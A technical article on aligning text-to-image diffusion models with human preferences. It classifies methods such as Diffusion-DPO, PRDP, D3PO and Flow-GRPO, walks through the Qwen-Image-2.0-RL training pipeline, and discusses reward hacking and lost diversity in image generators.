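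The right part to train also depends on whether the prompt or the image model causes the failure, and trying a few wordings by hand is an easy way to find out. If one wording reliably gives the right picture, the model can draw it and the problem is the prompt, so a prompt rewriter may be enough. The success of random paraphrases suggests that this is common. If no wording works, as with small file sizes or Stable Diffusion 1.4's dolphin on a bike, the image model is the part to train.

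Prompt rewriters can change what the user asked for, a risk the other methods mostly avoid. Promptist turned "The roof is wet from the rain" into a prompt for a digital painting. Hao and colleagues trace this bias to the Lexica prompts, most of which name an artist. The similarity check does little to prevent such changes, because a painting of a wet roof matches the words as well as a photograph does. PAE added the deck of a ship as the setting for a group of cigar-smoking cats, which Mo and colleagues count as a benefit.

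Much of the gain in aesthetic score seems to come from such additions. In one of PAE's ablations, a different reward kept the similarity at 0.28, but the aesthetic score stayed around 5.5, about the level of untouched prompts, so the rewriter had probably learned to add almost nothing. Because the additions are plain text, an interface can show the new prompt before generating the image, and the user can delete any additions they don't want.

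## Classifying a method: worked examples and disputed entries

A method's name and abstract are poor guides to its classification. TailorPO's abstract doesn't mention when the training images are made, and OP-GRPO is named for being off-policy although most of its images are fresh. A paper's algorithm and experimental setup usually contain enough information to answer all five questions. Based on these parts of the original papers, four of the seven methods that Wu and colleagues list as offline in their table are online.

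### Where to look in a paper

1. Find the line of the algorithm where the images come in. If they come from a dataset that existed before training, the method is offline. If a model generates them inside the training loop, go to step 2 before deciding.
2. Find out which weights that model uses and when they last changed. If they never change, someone could have generated the images in advance, and the method is still offline. If they do change, it is online, and the number of updates between changes shows how old the images get. (A store of past images makes them older.)
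3. Write down the loss and see what the judgment does in it. In a policy gradient, a score multiplies the log-probability of a denoising step. In reward weighting, it multiplies the denoising error. Reward-gradient methods differentiate the score, and DPO needs only to know which image won.
4. Trace the judgment back to its source. This takes two entries, one for who produced the labels and one for what the training loop queries.
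5. Find the weights that the optimiser changes. They are usually in the experimental setup, near words like "finetune", "frozen" or "LoRA".

If a paper has no pseudocode, a reader can use its loss to tell whether the method is online. The subscript on the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ gives the distribution that the images come from. If that distribution depends on $\theta$, or on a copy of $\theta$ that training refreshes, the method is online.

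The formula to use for this check is the one in the original paper. In their survey of diffusion alignment, Liu and colleagues write the clipped version of DDPO with images drawn from $p_{\text{ref}}$, which they define in their list of symbols as "typically the frozen initial policy". Taken literally, that would make DDPO offline. In the original paper, by Black and colleagues, the model generates the images with the weights it has at the start of each round, so DDPO is online.

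### An easy case: Diffusion-DPO

The Diffusion-DPO loss averages over triples $(c, x_0^w, x_0^l)\sim\mathcal{D}$, each containing a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image. Liu and colleagues define $\mathcal{D}$ as "the pre-collected preference dataset", so the method is offline under step 1.

The sampling regime is classified by the final loss, because that is the formula training uses. Halfway through the derivation, the noisy images come from $p_\theta$, which looks like sampling from the model under training, but the final loss replaces $p_\theta$ with $q$, the fixed process that adds noise to a finished picture.

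The images in the original experiments came from other generators, so there is no refresh to check for in step 2. The loss compares a preferred image with a rejected one, which makes the method DPO. Pick-a-Pic's users supplied the preference labels, and no other reward source is used during training. The optimiser updates the image model.

Even Diffusion-DPO fits the published definitions only loosely. Wu and colleagues define offline alignment as training on "collected human demonstrations", but Diffusion-DPO trains on Pick-a-Pic, which contains people's choices between generated images, not demonstrations of how to make them. Their scheme also leaves open whether Diffusion-DPO is off-policy, because they apply that term only to online methods. It is off-policy under Liu and colleagues' definition, which includes images from external models.

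### Four "offline" methods that generate images

**PRDP.** Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, give their training loop as pseudocode. In outline it reads:

```
for each epoch:
    θ_old ← θ
    draw N prompts
    draw B images per prompt, using the weights θ_old
    score the images with a reward model
    repeat K times:
        update θ to predict the score differences better
```

PRDP is online because it generates its images during training, with a model whose weights change every epoch. It is on-policy for the first of the $K$ updates and off-policy for the rest. The large runs used 64 prompts per epoch with eight images each, or 512,000 new images over 1,000 epochs.

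Deng and colleagues' method is online, but a reader could mistake it for offline because the paper's discussion of sampling begins with an offline version, which would use a fixed dataset from the pretrained model. They reject that version because such a dataset covers too little of what the model produces as it changes. Instead, they write, "we propose an online optimization procedure, inspired by online RL algorithms".

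The DPO label doesn't fit well either. PRDP uses DPO's algebra, but its loss is what Deng and colleagues call "a supervised regression objective", which fits the size of the difference between two scores. PRDP also has six ticks in the table where four would be enough. The experiments cover one task, text-to-image generation, and train one component. Deng and colleagues "finetune the full UNet weights" of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the UNet is the denoising network.

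**D3PO** is a rare case of online training with human judges. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in the experiments of *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*: "For each epoch, we use 4,000 prompts, generate two images per prompt". Training lasted ten epochs, so the model generated 80,000 images during training, and 16 people supplied at least 40,000 comparisons.

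A run of more than one epoch is online, even though each epoch collects its images before training on them. The second epoch's images come from a model that the first epoch has already changed, so they could not have been prepared before training began. A run that stopped after one epoch would be offline, because all its images would be collected before any training.

The source of D3PO's preference labels varies by experiment. In some runs, people picked out deformed hands or unsafe images, with 1,000 images per epoch for each task. In others, Yang and colleagues used file size or an aesthetic predictor to decide which image of a pair was preferred. The title's "without any reward model" is accurate for the runs with human judges, but the aesthetic predictor is effectively a reward model, even though D3PO uses only the order of its scores.

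**TailorPO**, described by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, trains the model while it is generating an image. At each step, the method draws two candidates for the next noisy image from the same starting point, estimates the reward of each and updates the model on the pair. Then "the preferred sample is taken as the input" for the next step. The updated model generates the next two candidates, so no stored dataset could supply them.

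This training is about as on-policy as possible, except in a variant called TailorPO-G, which uses the gradient of the reward to push the preferred candidate towards a higher score before training on it. That candidate is therefore no longer a plain sample from the current model. The reward source again depends on the run, since Ren and colleagues train for aesthetic scores, human preference and small file size.

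**Temporal DPO.** Here the authors settle the matter themselves by calling their routine online and off-policy.

The four mistakes probably have a common cause. Wu and colleagues write that DPO "operates on a fixed offline dataset", and they appear to have classified anything derived from DPO as offline. Of the seven methods they list as both offline and DPO, only Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO keep both labels. Someone with labelled images and no budget for generating more might choose PRDP because the table lists it as offline, but the published run needed half a million new images.

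### Entries with the wrong loss

The table's seventh offline entry, HF-T2I, is the 2023 method of Lee and colleagues. It is offline as published, but its loss isn't DPO. Wu and colleagues contradict the table in the survey's text, where they call the method a "reward-weighted likelihood maximization framework". Liu and colleagues also classify it as reward-weighted fine-tuning. Repeating the method in rounds makes it online, so its sampling entry depends on how it is run.

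Another mistake is to equate generative flow networks (GFlowNets) with consistency models, as Wu and colleagues do when they describe GFlowNets as "also coined as the consistency model". A GFlowNet is trained to generate images with probability proportional to their reward. A consistency model needs only one or a few steps to generate an image, because its network maps any noisy image directly to an estimate of the finished one. Since the first term describes a training objective and the second a type of generator, a method can be both.

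RLCM, which tunes a consistency model, belongs under reinforcement learning, although Wu and colleagues discuss it under "Others", next to the GFlowNet method DAG. They describe it as fine-tuning "via RL", with the generation steps treated as a sequence of decisions. This is DDPO's approach applied to a faster generator.

OPT2I appears under reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it changes no weights. The scheme has no category for methods that train nothing, so any such method ends up in the wrong one.

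### Entries with the wrong judge

DDPO has a tick for human feedback, but a single tick can't describe all four of its rewards. Only the aesthetic predictor was trained on people's ratings of images. The two file-size rewards use no human feedback, and the prompt-alignment reward relies on the vision-language model LLaVA.

The age of DDPO's images depends on the run too, because only the clipped version uses a batch for several updates.

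SPIN-Diffusion also has a tick for human feedback, although Wu and colleagues write that self-play removes "the need for human preference data". The tick is correct for the published run, which used images that had won comparisons in Pick-a-Pic as its curated set. If the curated images came from a photographer's portfolio instead, training would involve no comparisons, so the entry depends on the source of the images.

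### What the table leaves out

Wu and colleagues divide online methods into on-policy and off-policy in their text, but the table has no column for this. A single tick would not distinguish DDPO's clipped version from OP-GRPO. Both use images generated with older weights, but DDPO's images are at most three updates old, while OP-GRPO can keep a good trajectory for many rounds. A column naming the model that made the images would be more useful.

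Two of the entries, IPO and OnlineVPO, are for video, although the survey's subject is image generation and editing. They are also the only two methods listed as online DPO. Without them, the table would contain no online DPO at all, which would wrongly suggest that DPO for images always uses stored data. Moving D3PO, TailorPO and temporal DPO to the online half corrects that impression. (Readers who look up IPO should also know that the name has two meanings. Here it is iterative preference optimisation, in which a critic model ranks videos. Liu and colleagues use it for identity preference optimisation, a variant of the DPO loss from work on language models.)

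All the disputed entries come from the February 2025 version of the survey. The 2026 journal version may have corrected some of them, but its abstract doesn't show whether the table has changed. Anyone citing a classification from the survey should check the journal's table first.

### A different scheme: RLHF, DPO or test-time

Liu and colleagues begin with a simpler question: does the method train the generator or steer it at test time? They then divide the training methods into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and DPO. The two surveys agree on D3PO but disagree on four other methods:

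| Method | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2023) | DPO | RLHF |
| PRDP | DPO | RLHF |
| D3PO | DPO | DPO |
| PAE | RLHF | Test-time |
| OPT2I | RLHF | Test-time |

Liu and colleagues' scheme distinguishes methods by loss better than Wu and colleagues' table does. Within RLHF, it separates reward weighting, policy gradients and direct reward fine-tuning, which the table puts in one column. The scheme also has a category that suits OPT2I.

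Liu and colleagues' three families are meant to predict how many computing resources a method needs, but they don't do so reliably. They rate RLHF's needs as high, because of "multi-step rollouts" and stored trajectories, and DPO's as moderate. But D3PO, which they classify as DPO, also generates images and keeps every denoising step, while DRaFT-LV, on the RLHF side, needs no stored trajectory. They rate the scalability of RLHF as low, partly because training is unstable, although PRDP is in that family and its main achievement is stable training on more than 100,000 prompts. The resources a method needs depend heavily on whether it generates new images, and the families aren't sorted by that.

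The test-time family is also less uniform than Liu and colleagues' description of it as "training-free" suggests, because Promptist requires training. They place prompt optimisation under implicit guidance, which they define as working "without an external reward function". Promptist was trained with a reward, although it doesn't need one at inference.

Wu and colleagues' questions are more informative for classifying a single method, provided the answers come from the method's original paper. Liu and colleagues' subdivisions of RLHF work well as answers to the question about the loss.

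### Corrected entries

Flow-GRPO, OP-GRPO and DiffusionNFT all appeared after the first version of Wu and colleagues' survey. Flow-GRPO is easy to classify. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes it as an extension of GRPO to image generators, so its update is a policy gradient. DiffusionNFT is harder to classify because its training loop resembles reinforcement learning, generating new images and scoring each one, but its loss is a denoising error weighted by the reward. The table below therefore lists each method's loss instead of a family name.

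"Depends on the run" means that the entry changes between experiments, or would change if someone ran the same algorithm with different settings.

| Method | Online or offline | What made the images | Loss | Judge | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Offline | Other generators | DPO | Web users, before training | Image model |
| Lee and colleagues (2023) | Depends on the run: offline as published, online if repeated in rounds | The pretrained model, or the latest one | Reward weighting | A reward model trained on people's marks | Image model |
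| D3PO | Online | The model at the start of each epoch | DPO on single steps | Depends on the run: people, file size or an aesthetic predictor | Image model |
| PRDP | Online | A copy refreshed every $K$ updates | Regression on score differences | A reward model | Image model, all UNet weights |
| TailorPO | Online | The current model, at every step | DPO on single steps | Depends on the run: a reward model or file size | Image model |
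| DDPO | Online | Depends on the run: the current model, or one up to three updates old | Policy gradient | Depends on the run: file size, an aesthetic predictor or LLaVA | Image model |
| SPIN-Diffusion | Online from the second round | A curated source for winners; the model at the start of the round for losers | DPO against its own images | Depends on the run: whoever chose the curated images | Image model |
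| OPT2I | Neither; no training | The unchanged generator | None; a search over prompts | An automatic scorer | Nothing |
| Flow-GRPO | Online | The model at the start of the round | Policy gradient | Depends on the run: a rule or a reward model | Image model |
| OP-GRPO | Online | The model at the start of the round, plus stored trajectories from older ones | Policy gradient with an extra correction for age | Depends on the run: a rule or a reward model | Image model |
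| DiffusionNFT | Online | A running average of past weights | Reward-weighted denoising error, with bad images as negatives | Depends on the run: rules, reward models or both | Image model |

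## Choosing a combination: a decision procedure and the Qwen-Image-2.0-RL pipeline

The classification can also help a team choose a method for improving its generator. The team already knows what feedback and hardware it has, and those facts rule out most methods before it compares benchmark scores.

### Five questions in order

1. What feedback exists? Pairs suit DPO, likes on single images suit Diffusion-KTO, and several scored images per prompt suit Diffusion LAIR. If a program can check the picture, the team needs only prompts.
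2. Can the judge score new images during training? If it can't, training has to be offline, or at best a series of offline rounds with new labels for each.
3. Is the score differentiable? If it is, reward-gradient methods such as DRTune and LeapAlign usually need the least computation. If it isn't, the choice is between policy gradients such as Flow-GRPO and reward-weighted losses such as DiffusionNFT.
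4. How many images can the team afford to generate? The total is prompts per round, times images per prompt, times rounds. A team that can afford only one large batch can score it once and train offline on the best and worst images, as PNAPO does.
5. Which weights can the team change? LoRA is enough for many runs and saves memory. If the generator is closed, the same judge can train a prompt rewriter or guide a search over wordings.

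The second question matters most. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a comparison of alignment methods for language models, found that online methods did much better than offline ones when a good reward model or a checker labelled the data, but that offline methods could compete when only a preference dataset was available. The paper recommends training in rounds in both cases, with new human labels for each round if the team can pay for them.

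### A small team with 5,000 pairs

Suppose a children's book publisher has an open flow-matching model, two processors and 5,000 pairs of illustrations. In each pair, the publisher's editors have marked the illustration closer to the house style.

The editors can't sit inside a training loop, and 5,000 pairs are few for a reward model when PickScore had more than half a million. But the pairs can test existing scorers. If PickScore agrees with the editors on 70% of the pairs, about its accuracy on its own users' choices, it can stand in for them, and reward gradients become an option. If it agrees on 52%, it doesn't measure the house style. (With 5,000 pairs the margin of error is about 1.4 points.)

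The second case calls for offline DPO with LoRA. One pass over the pairs takes 20,000 forward passes, about as many as Flow-GRPO needs to generate 83 groups of 24 images. Two earlier studies used training runs of similar size. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (2025) made one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of ten, for 1,000 updates, though on an autoregressive generator. Esser and colleagues tuned the two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3 with 4,000 and 2,000 updates.

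Plain Diffusion-DPO can make the preferred image less likely, so the safeguard from Diffusion-SDPO is worth adding. If the publisher generated the illustrations with its own model and kept the starting noise, PNAPO is the better choice. The team should also hold back a few hundred pairs and stop training when the model's predictions of the editors' choices on those pairs stop improving. After that, a second set of labels on the tuned model's images would probably help more than further training on the first.

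### A team with a text reader and many processors

The second team makes posters and has a program that reads text in images, so it needs no labeled data, but it should choose its prompts with some care. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a compact set of prompts for its GRPO stage, in Chinese and English. They cover posters, title cards and product labels, with text ranging from short slogans to several lines.

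The program can score every new image, so training can be online. The rule itself still leaves a choice. Flow-GRPO's reward counts wrong characters. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), the report on a model that both understands and generates images, counts words instead:

$$R=\frac{\sum_w \min(g_w,o_w)}{\sum_w \max(g_w,o_w)}$$

where $g_w$ is how often word $w$ should appear and $o_w$ is how often the program finds it. If a sign should read "OPEN TODAY" and the image reads "OPEN TODEY", one word matches out of three different ones, so the reward is 0.33. The character rule gives 0.9. If the program reads the two words in the wrong order, the word rule still gives 1, while the character rule takes off points. The word rule therefore suits posters with scattered text, and the character rule is kinder to a model that is still learning to spell.

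Neither rule is differentiable, so the options are Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT or a related method. DiffusionNFT needed 150 rounds to reach 97% on rendered text. Each round used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, for a total of about 173,000 images, which is feasible with many processors.

The reader doesn't measure how attractive a poster is, so the team needs a second scorer. SenseNova-U1.5 alternates text-rendering prompts with ordinary ones and scores the ordinary ones with a preference model. Each prompt has only one scorer, so the method doesn't need to weigh spelling errors against visual appeal.

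### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL: training the judges

Large developers answer the five questions more than once because one system performs several tasks. The fullest public account of such a pipeline is *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, June 2026), which describes the preference training of Qwen-Image-2.0, a flow-matching model that generates and edits images.

The pipeline begins with people scoring single images. For the aesthetic judge, annotators marked each image from 1 to 5 for quality, such as lighting and texture, and for fidelity, such as correct anatomy. A vision-language model then learned to predict these marks. It reasons about the image, then assigns a probability to each possible mark. The reward is the average of the marks, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5 give a reward of 4.2.

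Pointwise training uses the squared error $(R-y)^2$ between the reward $R$ and the human mark $y$ as the loss. Pairwise training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the two images' rewards. If people gave two images a 5 and a 4, the pairwise loss is 0.31 whether the reward model outputs 5 and 4 or 3 and 2. The pointwise loss, summed over both images, is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second.

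Xu and colleagues trained a pointwise and a pairwise reward model, using the same vision-language architecture and images from the same pool of generators, and then used each to train the image model. The pointwise reward model led to finer texture and fewer artefacts. They attribute this to its absolute scores, which show how good each image is as well as which one is better.

The evidence is a set of sample images for three prompts, without a score or a user study. The annotators' instructions also differed. Those who compared pairs had to prioritize faithfulness to the prompt, then distortions, then texture, then appeal, while those who gave marks rated only quality and fidelity. So the two sets of labels differ in content as well as format.

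The explanation is also incomplete. As *CANDOR* (2026) points out, a reward in GRPO matters only through comparisons between images for the same prompt. Adding 2 to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so GRPO can't use the absolute level of the scores. It can use the sizes of the gaps between them, and pointwise marks may help by recording those sizes. A pair label is the same for images worth 5 and 4.9 as for images worth 5 and 1.

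*Pref-GRPO* (2025) instead builds its GRPO reward from pairwise preferences, for stability. *Z-Reward* (2026), like Qwen's judges, uses a distribution over scores. In a blind test, professional annotators preferred the trained model by a net 41.3%. The comparison was with the model before reward training, so it is not evidence against pairwise rewards.

### Training two specialists

Xu and colleagues trained one copy of the model for generation and another for editing. They scored the generation copy with three judges, one each for prompt-following, aesthetics and portraits. They scored the editing copy with one judge for instruction-following, and added a separate face-recognition scorer because the vision-language model missed small changes in a person's face.

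The judges use different scales, so the advantage of an image is a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x_i)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of judge $k$'s rewards within the prompt's group. An image might score 0.1 above average on prompt-following, where the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.5 below average on aesthetics, where the standard deviation is 1. With equal weights, its advantage is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whereas adding up the raw rewards would put it below average. The weights depend on the kind of prompt, so the portrait judge counts more for portraits and prompt-following counts more for typography.

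Before training, Xu and colleagues used the base model to generate a group of images for every candidate prompt. They kept a prompt only if the gap between the highest and lowest rewards among those images exceeded a threshold, which removes prompts that are too easy or too hard to learn from. Because they selected prompts using the base model, some may become too easy later in training.

The model generated images in 40 steps. When the loss covered all 40, reward hacking began within a few iterations. Training on a subset of mostly high-noise steps slowed it down. Those steps determine the layout, and Xu and colleagues consider them harder to exploit than the later ones. SenseNova-U1.5's aesthetic and text specialists are trained similarly, on a window of five steps from the first ten of 30.

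**Guidance.** Classifier-free guidance can be on or off while the model draws the images, and on or off in the loss. Xu and colleagues tried three combinations:

| Guidance while drawing | Guidance in the loss | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training became unstable, and the images ended as incoherent shapes |
| No | No | Rewards rose, but the model lost styles and the faces of well-known people |
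| Yes | No | Training stayed stable and the model kept its knowledge |

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL uses the third option, as does SenseNova-U1.5's infographic specialist. This option also takes less compute, because the loss doesn't require a prediction for the empty prompt.

The second row conflicts with other work. *V-GRPO* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained and tested without guidance, no longer needed it after online training, as DiffusionNFT's experiments had also suggested. Both findings may be right, because V-GRPO's tests were GenEval, rendered text and preference scores, which would not show whether a model had lost the ability to reproduce an actor's likeness.

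The third row seems to contradict DDPO, where training only the prediction made with the prompt quickly ruined the results. The loss may explain the difference. DDPO's importance ratio needs the probability of the step the sampler took, and that sampler used guidance. Xu and colleagues present the losses of both Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT but don't specify which they used. Their sampler is deterministic, which fits DiffusionNFT better because Flow-GRPO's loss requires random steps.

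The third combination is also harder to classify as on-policy or off-policy. The guided model generates the images, but the update changes the unguided prediction, so even newly generated images come from a different policy than the one being trained.

### Merging the specialists: on-policy distillation

The generation specialist may edit badly, and the editing specialist may generate badly. On-policy distillation combines them into one model, the student, which learns from the two specialists as teachers:

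1. The student starts as a copy of the base model. It draws an image without guidance, and training keeps every noisy image along the way.
2. The task decides which teacher to use.
3. At every noisy image, the student and the teacher each predict the velocity. The teacher uses guidance.
4. Training reduces the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c)-v_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\|^2\right]$$

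Suppose the teacher predicts 0.56 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.50 without it. At a guidance strength of $w=1$, the student's target is 2 × 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.62. If the student predicts 0.55, its squared error is (0.62 − 0.55)² = 0.0049. Training reduces this error without using a reward model. Once the student has learned to predict 0.62 directly, it no longer needs guidance.

The student has to train on its own noisy images because its mistakes produce images that the teacher never would, and it needs to learn how to recover from them. Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. The distance between the student's and the teacher's finished images is at most the square root of the average squared velocity difference along the student's own paths, multiplied by $e^{L}$, where $L$ measures how sharply the teacher's velocity can change between neighbouring images. At $L=5$ this factor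 is about 148, so the bound is more useful as a reason to reduce the velocity difference than as a prediction of how close the finished images will be. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a weighted version of the same squared difference from the KL divergence between random denoising steps.

The obvious alternative is to train one model on both tasks with all the rewards. Xu and colleagues tried it and found that the distilled model had sharper detail and preserved faces better, but they support this only with sample images. Fang and colleagues provide numbers for a related case. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and added one reward after another:

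| Training | GenEval | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 59% |
| GenEval reward | 94% | 65% |
| and a text reward | 89% | 91% |
| and PickScore | 82% | 86% |
| and DeQA, for image quality | 73% | 83% |
| Distillation from specialists | 92% | 94% |

Each added reward lowered the earlier scores, and distillation avoided most of that loss. The method in the last row also had other advantages, because its student was initialized by merging the specialists' weights or by training on their images, and it used an extra teacher to preserve the overall look.

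Later results are more mixed. In *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), jointly trained models scored below every specialist on that specialist's own task, while the distilled student beat the text specialist by 0.883 to 0.850. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), several specialists outperformed the student in their own fields. Chow, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models*, found that narrow reinforcement learning raised a teacher's target score by up to 28.2% but could lower its student's scores on unfamiliar editing tasks by up to 42.5%. Joint training preserved a broader range of skills. Distillation is therefore the natural choice when the specialists already exist or their judges are no longer available. Joint training is also worth testing if a team can still query every judge.

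Chow and colleagues also tested how many steps to use when comparing the student with the teacher. Querying the teacher at a few steps usually worked better for the same training time, while querying it at every step usually worked better for the same number of prompts. Qwen's loss covers every step. SenseNova-U1.5's developers compare a single step per image and stop generating the image once they reach it, which saves computation.

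### Results and evidence

Qwen-Image-Bench scores images with a judge model trained on more than 130,000 human-labelled images. On this benchmark, the overall score rose from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100. Creative generation gained most, from 58.22 to 64.94, while prompt-following rose only from 57.64 to 59.28. GPT Image 2 led the comparison with 64.69.

In an arena where people vote between anonymous images, the rating for generation rose from 1115 to 1193 and the rating for editing from 1256 to 1349. Under the usual Elo formula, leads of 78 and 93 points mean winning about 61% and 63% of direct comparisons. The arena is the stronger evidence because its votes come from people and were not used in training.

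Both results concern the pipeline as a whole. The comparisons supporting pointwise rewards, the guidance strategy and distillation are only visual. Xu and colleagues describe the effects of the prompt filter and the choice of steps without giving images or measurements. A team copying the pipeline has good reason to expect an improvement but little basis for deciding which parts it could leave out.

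### One system in several cells

Qwen-Image-2.0 also has a prompt rewriter. According to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), a language model with 9 billion weights first learned to expand short prompts, and GRPO then trained it on the images that a frozen generator drew from its rewrites. With the rewriter included, the system occupies these cells:

| Stage | Online or offline | What made the images | Loss | Judge | What learns |
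|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriter | Online | A frozen generator, from the current rewriter's prompts | Policy gradient | Vision-language models and rules | A language model |
| Generation specialist | Online | The model in training, with guidance | GRPO-based; exact form not stated | Three models trained on human marks | Image model |
| Editing specialist | Online | The model in training, with guidance | GRPO-based; exact form not stated | An instruction judge and a face scorer | Image model |
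| Distillation | Online, on-policy | The student, without guidance | Squared velocity difference | None; two teachers | Image model |

The rewriter's row is classified as online, even though the generator never changes, because the rewriter is the policy and the images could be generated only after it had written the prompts. Distillation uses neither rewards nor preferences, so it would fall under "others" in Wu and colleagues' survey. The human annotations were collected offline, but they trained the judges rather than the generator directly.

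### Other makers' pipelines

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL goes straight to online training. Several other developers ran DPO first:

| Model | Preference training, in order |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Offline DPO only |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Offline DPO, then GRPO |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) | DPO in two stages, then MixGRPO, SRPO and an in-house method |
| Z-Image (2025) | DPO, then GRPO |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL (2026) | Online specialists, then distillation |
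| SenseNova-U1.5 (2026) | Online specialists, then distillation; the infographic specialist also had DPO between two rounds of GRPO |

Esser and colleagues trained only rank-128 LoRA matrices for Stable Diffusion 3, an earlier model. In a study with 128 prompts, people preferred the tuned models for both quality and prompt-following.

For Qwen-Image, the model generated several images per prompt, and annotators chose the best and the worst. If a reference picture existed, it could serve as the preferred image. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses both "online" and "offline" for this DPO stage in one paragraph, but the stage is offline because its loss uses a prepared dataset of pairs. The developers did most of the preference training with DPO because it scales well, and kept GRPO for a small final refinement. GenEval rose from 0.87 to 0.91 over the two stages together, so the score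 doesn't show how much each contributed.

*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) uses each stage for a different purpose. DPO removes distortions, first with a large set of pairs and then with a smaller, better one. MixGRPO then targets prompt-following and appearance, and SRPO targets realism. *Z-Image* (2025) likewise describes DPO as the foundation for online GRPO with several rewards.

This order makes sense if the developer has many labelled pairs. Training on these pairs can correct common faults without any new images, and the compute-intensive online stage then starts from a better model. The starting problem for SenseNova-U1.5's infographic specialist was different: small, dense text. Its developers therefore used the text reader first, then DPO on curated pairs for the overall look, and finally a mixture of text and aesthetic rewards.

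## Checking the result: reward hacking, lost diversity and misleading scores

Preference training pushes the reward up, so a higher reward at the end is little evidence that the images are better. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while the images get worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. Every training strategy can produce it, but the kind of damage depends on the reward and the update rule.

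### What reward hacking looks like

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the token-based generator Janus-Pro on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each. With HPS as the reward, colours became oversaturated, and the other scores started to collapse soon after step 1,200. Using an object detector as the reward produced bare scenes centred on the requested objects. All the rewards led to structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

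Diffusion models show similar symptoms. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), 500 steps of training on HPS v3 led to attractive, people-centred pictures that violated the prompt's requirements. A reward for correct lettering can make the letters grow until they crowd out the scene. Other signs are over-smoothed skin, unrequested objects, and the same style or face recurring across random seeds.

Scorers also underrate good pictures. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture whose text is correct but so slanted that the text reader gave it only 0.50 out of 1. Such errors waste a good picture, but overrated pictures do more harm because training makes them more common.

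### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues checked their Flow-GRPO models with four quality measures on DrawBench, whose prompts are much more varied than the training templates. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward twice, once with the KL penalty and once without it:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
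|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Rendered text | No | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Rendered text | Yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

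With GenEval as the reward, the models trained with and without the penalty both reached 95% on it. Without the penalty, however, the score on DeQA, which measures distortions and texture damage, fell from 4.07 to 2.77, a drop that the GenEval scores did not reflect.

The PickScore runs without the penalty failed in another way. All four measures improved, probably because they overlap with PickScore, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this loss of diversity, which none of the four measures could show because each scores one picture at a time.

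Liu and colleagues' learning curves suggest that adding a penalty is not equivalent to stopping the unpenalised run early. The penalised runs took longer, but they eventually reached the same high reward with image quality intact. Some prompts still led to reward hacking.

The KL penalty for losing variety is fairly small because it grows logarithmically. If a model keeps only a fraction $f$ of the reference model's pictures, in their original proportions, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/f)$. This is 0.69 if the model drops half of them and 6.9 if it keeps only one in a thousand. Liu and colleagues' GRPO survey describes a method called DDRL that measures the divergence in the other direction, from real data to the model. That divergence becomes infinite if the model completely stops producing some kind of picture found in the data. DDRL's developers tested it in more than a million GPU-hours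 of experiments, with 10,000 human evaluations.

High scores on four metrics don't rule out visible faults, either. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one clean and one with artefacts, and counted how often each scorer rated the clean one higher. The aesthetic predictor did so for 42% of pairs and DeQA for 51%, no better than chance. UnifiedReward reached 65% and ImageReward 68%, with ties counted as half. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward, a vision-language model prompted to look for unrealistic details, reached 80%.

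### Gains on one reward, losses on another

Zheng and colleagues, who developed DiffusionNFT, ran the three released Flow-GRPO models through every reward, not only the one each had trained on:

| Training reward | GenEval | Rendered text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPS v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, with guidance) | 63% | 59% | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| GenEval | 95% | 66% | 22.51 | 0.293 | 0.274 |
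| Rendered text | 66% | 92% | 22.41 | 0.290 | 0.280 |
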